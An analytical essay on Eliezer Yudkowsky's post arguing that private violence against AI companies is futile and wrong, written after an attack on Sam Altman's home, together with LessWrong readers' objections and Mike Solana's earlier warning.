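Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on 13 April, three days after the attack. In most of it, he argues that someone who shares his fear has no reason to attack anybody. He also complains about being misquoted.

He first argues that people can predict and avoid lawful force, unlike unlawful force, at least in a well-run country. He concedes that such laws can still be terrible. A peasant may have to hand over two thirds of the harvest and get little in return, but a peasant who does is at least safe from being shot. With private violence, nobody knows who might attack or what would satisfy them.

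He also argues that removing one person or company would not bring about the worldwide halt he thinks necessary. If Demis Hassabis decided that Google DeepMind should close, he would be fired and replaced. If Google's founders shut down all of the company's AI research, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere. He asks anyone who still thinks an attack would help to imagine reading that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company's headquarters, and to consider whether they would conclude that superintelligence was never going to happen.

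He argues that the belief that AI will kill everyone doesn't justify private violence, however certain the believer is, because the violence wouldn't work: "Even if you offer your soul to the Devil, the Devil is not buying." He adds that it would also harm the cause. Movements with nonviolent doctrines succeed more often, he says, especially in countries with functioning police, while violent ones lose the sympathy of the public and of politicians, both of which a ban on superintelligence needs.

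Yudkowsky also addressed "any impressionable young people who may consider themselves humanity's defenders". He had seen some accelerationists taunt people who fear extinction over their nonviolence, both before and after the attack. He told his readers that someone who taunts you into a fight expects to benefit from it, and that accelerationists would be afraid of provoking violence if it could stop AI.

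This is a clever argument to use with an angry 20-year-old, but it depends on the taunters having worked out what would happen. Many people who taunt others online just want attention or want to show that an opponent is a hypocrite. A commenter also pointed out that one of the posts Yudkowsky quoted was a joke making the same point he was. Yudkowsky said that the taunters were "bad apples" and that other accelerationists had objected to them.

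He ends by discussing how much a movement's leaders should answer for. He thinks it is reasonable for society to penalize a faction that gains from violence, even if its leaders disown the attackers, because otherwise leaders could send assassins and deny everything. But if the penalty is too heavy, the other side gains by provoking an attack. He compares this to police who let looters join a march and then stop the marchers from restraining them. He thinks leaders must ask their followers to behave, but that this can't be expected to work every time, because some people in any population are mentally ill.

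Some people had gone further and called any criticism of AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence by some unknown person more likely. Yudkowsky replied that this would let one madman decide what everyone else may discuss. He thought silence was becoming more dangerous, citing Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found serious security flaws in every major operating system and browser. He wrote that such a model, if misused or out of control, could have taken down the American power grid, and called this "observation and mere reality". The security flaws had been observed, but the claim about the power grid was still a prediction, though a less far-fetched one than it would have been in 2023.

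By Yudkowsky's own standard, the TIME essay should have asked readers not to attack anyone. He had said on Twitter before the essay that he rejected violence by individuals, and he said so again afterward, but most TIME readers would not have seen either statement.

### Is it enough to say that violence wouldn't work?

Several LessWrong readers agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion but objected to his kind of argument, because "It wouldn't work" leaves open what he would think if it did. One reader said that people had asked Yudkowsky more or less that, and that he had replied on Twitter that he had said no such thing, linking to his old essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

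That essay, from 2008, gives a better answer than the new post does. Yudkowsky argued that human brains are good at finding noble reasons for what they already want to do, particularly when it involves power. People who conclude that some terrible act would serve the greater good should therefore distrust the conclusion, even if they can't find the mistake in their reasoning. This argument rules out an attack without requiring any knowledge of the chip market. It applies especially to someone in a psychotic episode, who can't check his own reasoning.

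The same reader explained why the long argument made people uneasy. Most people want to hear that terrorism is wrong. When they instead get several pages on why it would be ineffective, they notice that the speaker holds an unfamiliar moral theory and might later reach a different conclusion. The reader had some sympathy with such theories and was not confident that ordinary morality holds up in extreme situations.

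Yudkowsky also made moral claims in the post. He called private attacks "bad unlawful things", said that people who fear extinction may be good people with morals, and ended by hoping to save everyone, "Sam Altman too". He wished Altman "no fear of violence" beyond the ordinary force of law, "nor fire in the night". He deliberately emphasized the futility of such attacks because good people might accept a moral appeal but others would not, and he wanted "one analysis that answers for all".

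Arguing first that violence wouldn't work was probably the right choice for the person Yudkowsky most needed to reach. Someone planning an attack has already set aside the thought that it is wrong, or has persuaded himself that it isn't. But it was the wrong order for everyone else. The public wanted to know whether Yudkowsky's followers were dangerous, and a prohibition that depends on facts about the AI industry is less reassuring than an unconditional one. Other people in AI safety said outright that trying to murder Altman was evil. Yudkowsky could have said so first, and then explained that it also wouldn't work, without losing anything.

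The futility argument also has gaps. One commenter thought Yudkowsky made local efforts sound too useless, since closing a leading laboratory might give people months more to pass a global law or make progress on alignment. The commenter was writing about lawful efforts, but if delay is valuable, an attacker might believe he was causing it. Another reader replied that political violence makes it harder to build the coalition that a global law needs. That seems right, and the attack on Altman's home is not known to have delayed anything.

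Another reader thought the comparison with killing puppies to cure a child's cancer would not convince anyone tempted by violence, because Altman has some influence on AI, whereas puppies have none on cancer. The reader suggested comparing the violence to a man deciding to bomb nuclear power plants to fight cancer. Nuclear power is loosely connected to the disease, but he is wrong about what his bombs would achieve. This analogy is better because it describes a mistake that people actually make.

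Readers also disagreed about whether violence has worked in the past. One cited the American revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks as violent movements that won, and added that some former members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, ended up in comfortable university posts. Others replied that Yudkowsky had limited his claim mainly to countries with functioning police, and that a former bomber getting a good job doesn't mean the bombing achieved its aims.

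A commenter who had reviewed the research on protest was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but gave only a 40% chance that violence backfires. That is much weaker than Yudkowsky's claim that violence harms the cause. Another commenter objected that few academics would want to publish a paper showing that violent protest works. In experiments on radical flanks by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics badly damaged the group that used them but slightly helped a separate, moderate one. If that holds here, how much the attack hurts PauseAI depends largely on whether the public thinks Moreno-Gama belonged to it.

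### Lawful force where the law is bad

The most probing objections were to the distinction between violence by states and violence by individuals. One commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but saw no argument that only states can provide it, citing the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules the king was breaking. The commenter went further, writing that we should "neither expect nor hope" that sane people will hold back from acting against people who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

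That is one anonymous comment under a post arguing against violence. Still, it supports the critics' claim that some readers will draw this inference. Another reader asked what people should do when the government won't act and the industry can outspend everyone else in politics. Someone replied that anyone who turns from politics to force has to beat the American and Chinese militaries, which is much harder than winning a vote.

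A reader in Russia found Yudkowsky's distinction unintuitive and worked out why a day later. The reader explained that Russian laws are often written so that everybody breaks them, which lets the government punish whomever it likes. Such force is lawful, but people can't avoid it. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had said he was describing a well-run state, but his halt has to cover Russia too, and it would give governments that already abuse the law a new offense to charge people with. The reader thought a ban might work there anyway if somebody convinced Putin that superintelligence would kill him.

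Yudkowsky's warning about noble reasons for terrible acts also applies to governments. A president who is certain that a foreign data center will end the world might also be wrong. A treaty helps because several governments must agree on the rule in advance and publish it. MIRI's draft weakens that protection by letting a single member decide to attack and explain its decision afterward.

### Solana's warning, three years on

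In April 2023 Mike Solana told Yudkowsky, "You're going to get someone killed." Solana expected the danger to come from an unstable person looking for a reason. Nobody has died, but the attack was close enough to his warning that he could reasonably feel vindicated. Moreno-Gama's lawyer says his client was psychotic.

Solana had also argued that anyone who truly believed in the coming apocalypse would take up arms. According to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". He meant his sincerity in calling for murder, whereas Solana had doubted that Yudkowsky sincerely believed in the apocalypse. But the two ideas are uncomfortably close, because the accused attacker and a critic of the doomers both treated violence as the proof of conviction. Yudkowsky had spent much of his post attacking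 that idea.

One case can show that a person who fears human extinction may also be accused of attempted murder, but not how often this happens or whether the TIME essay made it more likely. Answering those questions would require knowing how many people hold the belief, how many of them become violent, and how many similar people attack someone over a different cause. More than 100,000 people signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Few of them think doom is certain, but if such fears commonly led to violence, one would expect more than a handful of attacks by now.

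The defense's account doesn't rule out the rhetoric as an influence either. Psychosis may explain why a person acts on an idea without explaining where the idea came from, and Solana's warning was about people in that condition. Lawyers on both sides also have reasons to simplify. Ward's client does better if the attack was a symptom of illness, while the prosecutors' case for murderous intent is stronger if he meant what he wrote. A trial may settle what he intended when he went to Altman's house without addressing who first convinced him that everyone was going to die.
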